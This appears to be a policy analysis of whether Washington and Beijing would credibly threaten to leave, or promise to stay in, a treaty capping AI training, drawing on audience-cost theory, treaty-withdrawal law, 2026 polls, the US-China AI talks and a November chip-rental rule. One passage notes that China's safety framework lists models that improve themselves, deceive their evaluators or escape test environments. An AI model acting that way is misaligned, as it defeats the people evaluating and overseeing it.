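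Their last objection is that authoritarian leaders who receive a threat don't understand a democracy's audience costs as the theory expects. An American president might face real punishment for backing down and still fail to convince Beijing of it.

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz had already replied to evidence of this kind. If leaders avoid threats that would be politically damaging to abandon, audience costs can shape what they say without ever showing up in a crisis. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think the main reason is that such bluffs are bad policy. Levy and colleagues' results are a better reply, because approval differed even when the final policy was the same. However, their participants read a few sentences about an unnamed president and had little else to judge by, whereas real voters also have party loyalties and opinions about the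 dispute. Audience costs are probably real, but their effect is small compared with that of the public's view of the policy itself.

A leader may also accept the penalty for backing down if the agreement is worth keeping. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, which estimates this penalty with a model of repeated crises, gives the example of a country that backs down despite a high penalty because it expects a stable peace afterwards. A government that expected a training limit to last would likewise have good reason to accept some embarrassment, so a threat to leave a successful treaty is harder to believe.

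### Audiences in China

Chinese leaders may still have domestic audiences to worry about, even though voters cannot remove Xi Jinping. In many autocracies, senior officials can punish a leader if they act together, and statistical work on military disputes has found that most autocracies are no worse than democracies at generating audience costs. But the risk of punishment makes a threat more credible only if foreign governments can see it. Divisions within the Chinese leadership are hard to observe from outside, so this source of credibility is probably weak.

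In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss proposes that the Chinese government sends a more visible signal when it allows or prevents anti-foreign protests. Such protests are dangerous for the government because they can turn against it and are hard to suppress once they have grown. Allowing them shows that it is willing to take a risk and makes a later compromise harder, while preventing them shows that it wants to keep the dispute under control. Beijing allowed large protests after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but held them back in 2001 after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane.

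Weiss and Allan Dafoe later tested the public's side of this argument with two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes (*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, 2019). Respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, as audience-cost theory predicts. But they approved of vague threats even when the government did nothing afterwards, and they were more accepting of restraint if the government said China would succeed later. A Chinese leader could therefore gain support at home by vaguely threatening to leave an AI treaty, without having to act. An explicit ultimatum would be riskier, and foreign governments should take it more seriously.

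AI is also an unlikely subject for nationalist protest. A suspected training run in a foreign data centre probably wouldn't bring out a crowd overnight, as a bombed embassy can. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet of China's public discussion of AI to government control. If the government can easily stop an argument about AI, it risks little by allowing one, so allowing it is only weak evidence that the government would carry out a threat to withdraw.

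Foreign governments also know little about what Chinese citizens want from AI policy. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, surveyed students at Tsinghua University partly because public data on Chinese attitudes to AI is rare. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in China and the United States, in which people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least, so either government could probably persuade its own public that the other had cheated.

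### Who can take the United States out of a treaty

The US Constitution requires the president to get the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty, but it doesn't specify who can end one. In December 1978 President Carter gave notice that the United States would leave its defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding whether Carter had the power to end the treaty. Four justices thought the matter was a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress had not formally opposed the president.

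Presidents have since treated the decision to leave a treaty as theirs alone. When George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty, 32 members of the House of Representatives sued him, and a federal court dismissed their case too. Donald Trump left the INF Treaty without a vote in Congress. In 2019, Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory to observe military forces. Trump gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and his administration's lawyers later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

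On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations and agreements. They included the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Congress did not vote on the departures. Leaving the climate convention requires a year's notice. For many of the UN bodies, the order meant ending American participation and funding as far as the law allowed. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the climate convention by relying on the Senate's 1992 approval.

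A president who threatened to leave a training limit would therefore face little legal resistance. The threat is more believable when no court or legislature can punish the president for leaving. Leaving would be easier still if the limit were an executive agreement, which a president makes without the Senate's treaty procedure.

The same freedom makes it harder to believe an American promise to stay. Under Plan A's timetable, the agreement would be signed in 2029 and the pause would end in 2040, with new presidential terms beginning in 2033 and 2037. If each new term brought a one-in-five chance of a president who would withdraw from the agreement, it would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving both.

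China might then be more tempted to cheat, because it would have less to lose from the collapse of an agreement that might end anyway. A one-in-five chance every four years is about 5.6 per cent a year. If this is added to a discount rate of 10 per cent in the earlier example of reciprocal exit, cheating would have to be detected within about six years, rather than about nine, for the threat of exit to deter it.

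Congress could try to strengthen a promise to stay in an agreement. A law passed in 2023 forbids the president to leave NATO without either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No president has tested it. A similar law for a training limit would reassure partners but weaken the president's threats to leave, unless Congress also voted to support leaving under a stated condition. Such a vote would be stronger evidence that the threat is serious than a president's speech. Schultz argues that other governments take a threat more seriously when the opposition party supports it, because the opposition has less reason to help the president bluff.

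Domestic rules for companies may matter more than treaty membership. The United States would need such rules to enforce a training limit. If Congress wrote the limit into ordinary law without linking it to the treaty, the law would still bind companies after a president left the treaty, until Congress changed it. A president could cancel rules made by executive order on the day of withdrawal. To judge how quickly American companies could resume training above the limit, partners would need to read the domestic rules as well as the withdrawal clause.

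### What polls on AI measure

Voters may not be able to stop a president from leaving an agreement, but they can influence whether the president wants to. In an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes this as a view of AI development in the United States. The poll doesn't show whether respondents would want their country to stay in an international agreement, particularly one that might not bind China.

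Other polls give similar results on pace, but the answers offered affect how the remaining responses divide. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 63 per cent chose "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", while 16 per cent were not sure. The two polls were months apart, but some people who called the pace about right or too slow in the autumn poll may have had no opinion.

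Asking people whether they agree with a policy can make support for slowing AI development look stronger. In a 2023 survey, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that 48.9 per cent of respondents thought AI development was too fast, but 71 per cent agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". People often agree with a statement when nobody mentions the policy's possible drawbacks.

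Even when polls mention China, responses vary with how the question describes the choice. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. But Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 per cent said it was not too important, or not at all important,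 for the United States to lead the world in AI.

Support for an outright stop also depends on the conditions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Leaving a treaty that only caps training is a different choice from stopping or pausing development.

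The poll question closest to one about a treaty comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, which found that 74 per cent of Americans (82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats) did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI. Someone who holds this view might want the United States to stay out of a treaty, insist on inspectors, or leave if China refused them. Americans may still be open to international control. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important but preferred multinational or public-private partnerships to manage the most advanced systems.

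These results probably help a president who demands verification more than one who wants to leave without giving a reason. People who distrust China are likely to support a demand for inspectors, and people who want slower AI might too, since an agreement that one side ignores won't slow AI much. If China refused inspectors, people who want slower AI might still want to keep the limit, because dropping it would speed up American development.

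According to the Los Angeles Times report, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and Republicans care more about competing with China. A Republican president could therefore face less resistance from the party's own voters to leaving a limit, while a Democratic president could be under more pressure to stay. To measure this pressure, pollsters would have to describe to voters a signed treaty and the president's reason for leaving it.

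### What companies would gain from leaving

A training limit would affect a few companies far more than it would any individual voter. These companies have bought chips and built data centres partly in the hope of selling better models. Under a limit they could still earn money from permitted models, but investors who had paid for the next generation would have to wait. If the government left the agreement, the companies could start training those new models on much of the same hardware. This would give them a strong reason to push for withdrawal and to keep staff ready, which would make the government's threat to leave more believable and its promise to stay less so.

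Some companies might still prefer the limit. A company with the best permitted model could do well while its competitors were unable to overtake it by training a larger one. Executives also worry about the risks. Finke notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. An executive who wants everyone to slow down can still lobby for withdrawal if they suspect that a foreign rival has not slowed down.

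Companies may also find ways around a limit without asking their government to leave. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, from China Focus at the University of California San Diego, describes how most American companies rerouted their business when Democratic and Republican administrations tried to pull them out of China with tariffs and export controls. Under an AI treaty, companies might rent computing power in a country that had not joined, or divide a large project into runs that each stayed below the limit. Their government could truthfully deny having ordered a violation, but its partners might regard the workarounds as cheating and prepare to leave.

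Partners can learn something from what companies invest in. If American companies kept building clusters designed for training runs far above the limit, their investors would probably expect the limit to end.

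## What Washington, Beijing and other governments have said and done

American and Chinese officials talked about AI often in 2026, and in their main public statements they rejected limits, set conditions for talks or claimed freedom of action. In those statements they did not threaten to leave an agreement limiting AI training or set conditions for staying in one, and neither government belongs to such an agreement. Officials may have said more in private, as Khrushchev did to McCloy in 1961.

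### The talks of 2026

The United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting was a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. More than two years passed before the next official talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable, given how fast AI was developing. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

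The US and China held the first session of their AI talks in September, during talks on trade. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the two sides. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Because the same officials handle tariffs, they could exchange a concession on AI for one on trade, but a trade dispute could also end the AI talks.

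Trump and Xi announced the results after a summit in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical texts. The governments would hold a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for it.

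Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the incident channel might carry reports of AI agents (programs that act on their own) breaking into websites or networks, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Neither commitment obliges them to report a training run. A suspicious government could use the channel to ask quickly about a warning sign, but the other government would decide what to disclose.

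The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September session, proposed a hotline and four other steps. The two governments would define the kind of threat that would justify slowing AI down, start a working group on how to do it, publish research on controlling AI, and issue a joint presidential statement on the danger of losing control. The summit produced the hotline and a date for further talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks this may be close to the most the two countries can manage at present.

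On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he described their understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. No written statement from the meeting mentions this, according to VOA. In the Chinese account, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control.

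Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council supports the idea but told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would still be "involved" in such a decision. Neither government can easily observe how the other's officers decide, so either could secretly ignore the understanding and would have little reason to leave it openly.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that session took place. All these arrangements leave both countries free to train models of any size, so a government would gain no new freedom to train by leaving the dialogue.

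### What American officials have said about limits

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The same day, he told Fox News that he and Xi favoured moderate regulation for safety and wanted to work together on sensible rules (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, *Trump*, 2026).

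Trump may object to a global regulator but be willing to agree on rules with Xi. But he hasn't named any such rule, and in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A cap on training would be much more restrictive than a hotline.

Bessent's remark that the United States can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause" sounds like a condition as well as a refusal. The Center for American Progress offers two interpretations: either he meant it, and Chinese cooperation could change the American position, or he didn't, and the United States would refuse whatever China did. On the first interpretation, Washington might join a limit that China had visibly accepted and want to leave if China stopped complying, but Bessent didn't say so.

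The US government has already restricted its own companies' release of AI models. The Center for American Progress describes a secret licensing system for frontier models that is officially voluntary. Officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These measures probably cost the companies money, but they apply only after a model has been trained.

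Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in a November post that lawmakers should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about the danger of losing control of AI. Her post didn't commit Congress to anything, and it called for American legislation rather than an agreement with China.

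### Proposals to slow AI and verify it

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (AI research that AI systems carry out themselves). The letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed, does not specify what pacing would involve.

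The think tank IFP has outlined a plan in which officials would identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or new uses for existing models. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

This version of pacing would be harder for a rival to check than a limit on FLOP, because inspectors would have to know what a company's computers were researching as well as how much computing they did. IFP wants the United States to start building the means of verification now. Under its proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, would lead a consortium with industry to develop the technology, provide hardware for testing it and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre.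 Charities would fund prizes, and two government research agencies would run their own programmes. The United States would also use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

If Washington had a working data centre of this kind, it could let Chinese experts examine the site before asking for the same access in return, which would make it harder for Beijing to justify a refusal. Paying for the data centre would show that the United States wanted verification, but not that it would withdraw from an agreement that lacked it.

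IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign AI computing without those countries' help. That would add more credibility to a threat to withdraw if others cheat, because the United States could act on what it found even if China never admitted an inspector. These are all recommendations, and none commits the government to accepting a limit or withdrawing from one.

### What the November chip rule signals

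The Commerce Department released its rule on renting advanced chips remotely on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

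This unit is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. At the speed assumed for the MIRI draft, 750 H100s would pass that draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days but would need more than 40 years to reach 10^27. A Chinese company could therefore rent too few chips to cross the threshold and still train a model that the MIRI draft would ban. The rule doesn't limit training by American companies.

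The government had reasons for the rule that have nothing to do with a training limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the rule as a response to the rental business, which grew in South-East Asia as export controls tightened. The rule also came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal over alleged Chinese spying. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which suggests that government agencies disagreed about it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent's department was therefore helping to restrict Chinese access to chips while he led the talks with Beijing.

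The rule isn't a good signal of how the United States would behave under a training limit, even though it could cost American suppliers sales. Suppose 90 per cent of governments that would later leave such a limit tighten their chip controls first, and so do 80 per cent of those that would stay. An observer who initially thought a government equally likely to leave or stay would, after seeing it tighten its controls, put the chance of leaving at only 53 per cent.

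The rule could still affect what each country expects to gain by leaving. If it keeps Chinese companies short of computing power, China would do worse in an open race and the United States would do better, so American threats to leave would become more credible and Chinese threats less so.

Suppliers' records may also help American officials find out which Chinese companies rent American chips abroad. Suppliers must keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These records would reveal little about chips inside China, and the rule doesn't give Beijing similar information about American companies.

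### China's conditions, rules and chips

Beijing has been friendlier than Washington to international rules on AI, but its main statements are no more specific about training. In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules, as Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports. When the organisation launched in 2026, he said AI must stay under human control. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman emphasised the United Nations' central role and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

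China Central Television, the state broadcaster, set out the most specific Chinese conditions for talks around the beginning of September, in a post that many observers took as a guide to Beijing's position. The sides would have to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and the United States would first have to show that any rules also bound its own companies. The post mentioned public disclosure and independent audits of companies such as Anthropic.

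The second condition is a demand for verification, which resembles a threat not to join unless the United States accepts checks. However, it comes from a broadcaster rather than a minister and concerns rules that don't exist yet. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met much of the demand, partly because an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. Beijing might reasonably doubt that one state's law will restrain every large American developer.

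When a journalist asked China's foreign ministry on 14 September about calls to slow frontier AI, the spokesman replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would disrupt global governance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to how Americans had framed the issue, not taking a position on the pace of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed slowing AI alongside measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on chip sales to China. Chinese officials might suspect that the proposal was meant mainly to hold their country back.

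China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists several dangers that worry American companies, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it isn't legally binding. China's binding rules on generative AI let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. They apply when a company offers a service to the public, so they might not cover a developer that never released its model. As Zhao describes them, the rules also don't give an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory while it trains a model.

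On 13 November China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for more cooperation on AI and opposed treating too many issues as matters of security, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Beijing regards American chip controls as an attempt to slow China's development. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) expect further controls to push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency.

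Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under American licences. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says this is because they are trying to build their own. He also thinks they are many years behind, though he has a political interest in saying so. A Chinese chip industry would make it easier for Beijing to leave an agreement limiting AI training, because the United States couldn't cut off its chip supply. But any government facing these export controls would have commercial and military reasons to want its own chips, even if it never expected to sign such an agreement.

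### Other governments

On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration in San Francisco promising to protect sensitive technologies and AI supply chains, as ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. The declaration does not limit training, so Britain's signature is weak evidence of its position on such a limit. When a journalist asked about the declaration the next day, a Chinese spokeswoman said countries should not form closed and exclusive groups, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

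If Washington left an agreement limiting AI training, its partners in groups of this kind might help it obtain chips and materials. Partners that belonged to the agreement themselves could also press Washington to stay.

### Sorting words from evidence

The table applies the earlier distinction between cheap talk and costly signals to the American and Chinese record. Some expensive acts can be fully explained in another way, so they reveal little about a government's plans for a training limit.

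| Statement or act | Kind of evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" | Cheap talk | He could later call an agreement with Xi something else |
| Trump's interest in rules with Xi | Cheap talk | He has not named a rule |
| Bessent's refusal to pause | Cheap talk | It costs him little if China's position changes |
| The Chinese broadcaster's conditions | Cheap talk | The government can ignore a broadcaster's post |
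| Human involvement in military decisions | Cheap talk | Neither side can check it |
| The incident channel | Mostly cheap talk so far | Agreeing to talk costs little |
| American curbs on releasing models | Another explanation | Officials want to prevent misuse of the models |
| The November chip rule | Another explanation | It closes a gap in export controls |
| China's chip programme | Another explanation | Companies need a secure supply |
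| New data centres in either country | Another explanation | Companies can earn money from them |

None of these statements and actions is a clear costly signal that a government would leave a training limit or stay in one. American curbs on model releases probably come closest. A government that opposed all restraint would be less likely to take its own companies' products off the market, so the curbs are modest evidence that Washington could accept a limit it considered necessary for security.

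The two governments could learn more about each other from the incident channel as they use it. Promptly reporting an embarrassing accident in one of its own laboratories would be damaging for a government, and one that planned to hide its work would be less willing to do it. Neither government would learn much about the other if the channel carried only reports of attacks by criminals.

A costly signal that a state is willing to leave would have to be more specific, like the automatic exit law suggested earlier. For example, China could keep a large declared cluster idle, at great expense, and say publicly that it would train AI on it if inspectors didn't get access to American sites.

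### Why each government might leave or stay

The strongest case that the United States would leave starts with its lead in AI, which Trump values. He has spoken against international controls and has kept tightening access to chips, and a president can leave a treaty without much legal resistance. If American officials expected to win an open race, they could leave over a fairly weak suspicion of cheating. In the earlier example, where staying is worth 10 − 30*p*, a government that values a race at 2 leaves once it puts the chance of cheating above 27 per cent.

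Trump's speeches against AI limits may be a poor guide to what the United States would do after signing an agreement. Because he has opposed limits so strongly, he would probably sign only after something changed his mind, such as a serious accident or evidence that China would comply. Officials have already restricted American models for security reasons, and a cap on training wouldn't by itself prevent Washington from keeping its chip controls. The United States could then stay in the agreement while holding an advantage in chips for running permitted models, which would make membership more attractive to Washington and less attractive to Beijing.

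The best argument that China would leave is that it might come to see the limit as unfair. If the limit kept American models in the lead while export controls stayed in place, Chinese officials might decide that it had become a tool of competition, as their state broadcaster warned. McGuire notes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If domestic factories began to supply enough advanced chips, Beijing would no longer need American permission to try. It could also leave without facing a free press or an election.

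A limit would restrain the American companies that are ahead of China's. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably sees a careless American laboratory as a greater danger than a Chinese one. If so, Beijing would lose one of its main protections by leaving the agreement, because American laboratories could then train without limits again. China might also catch up more easily while the limit kept the leader from advancing, as in Gan's model.

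China's shortage of advanced chips strengthens this case for now. If a race is worth −8 to China in the same example, China stays in the agreement unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above 60 per cent. If Chinese-made chips later raise that value to −2, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. These values are invented, but they show how a successful chip programme could make a Chinese threat to leave more credible even if Beijing's public statements stayed the same.
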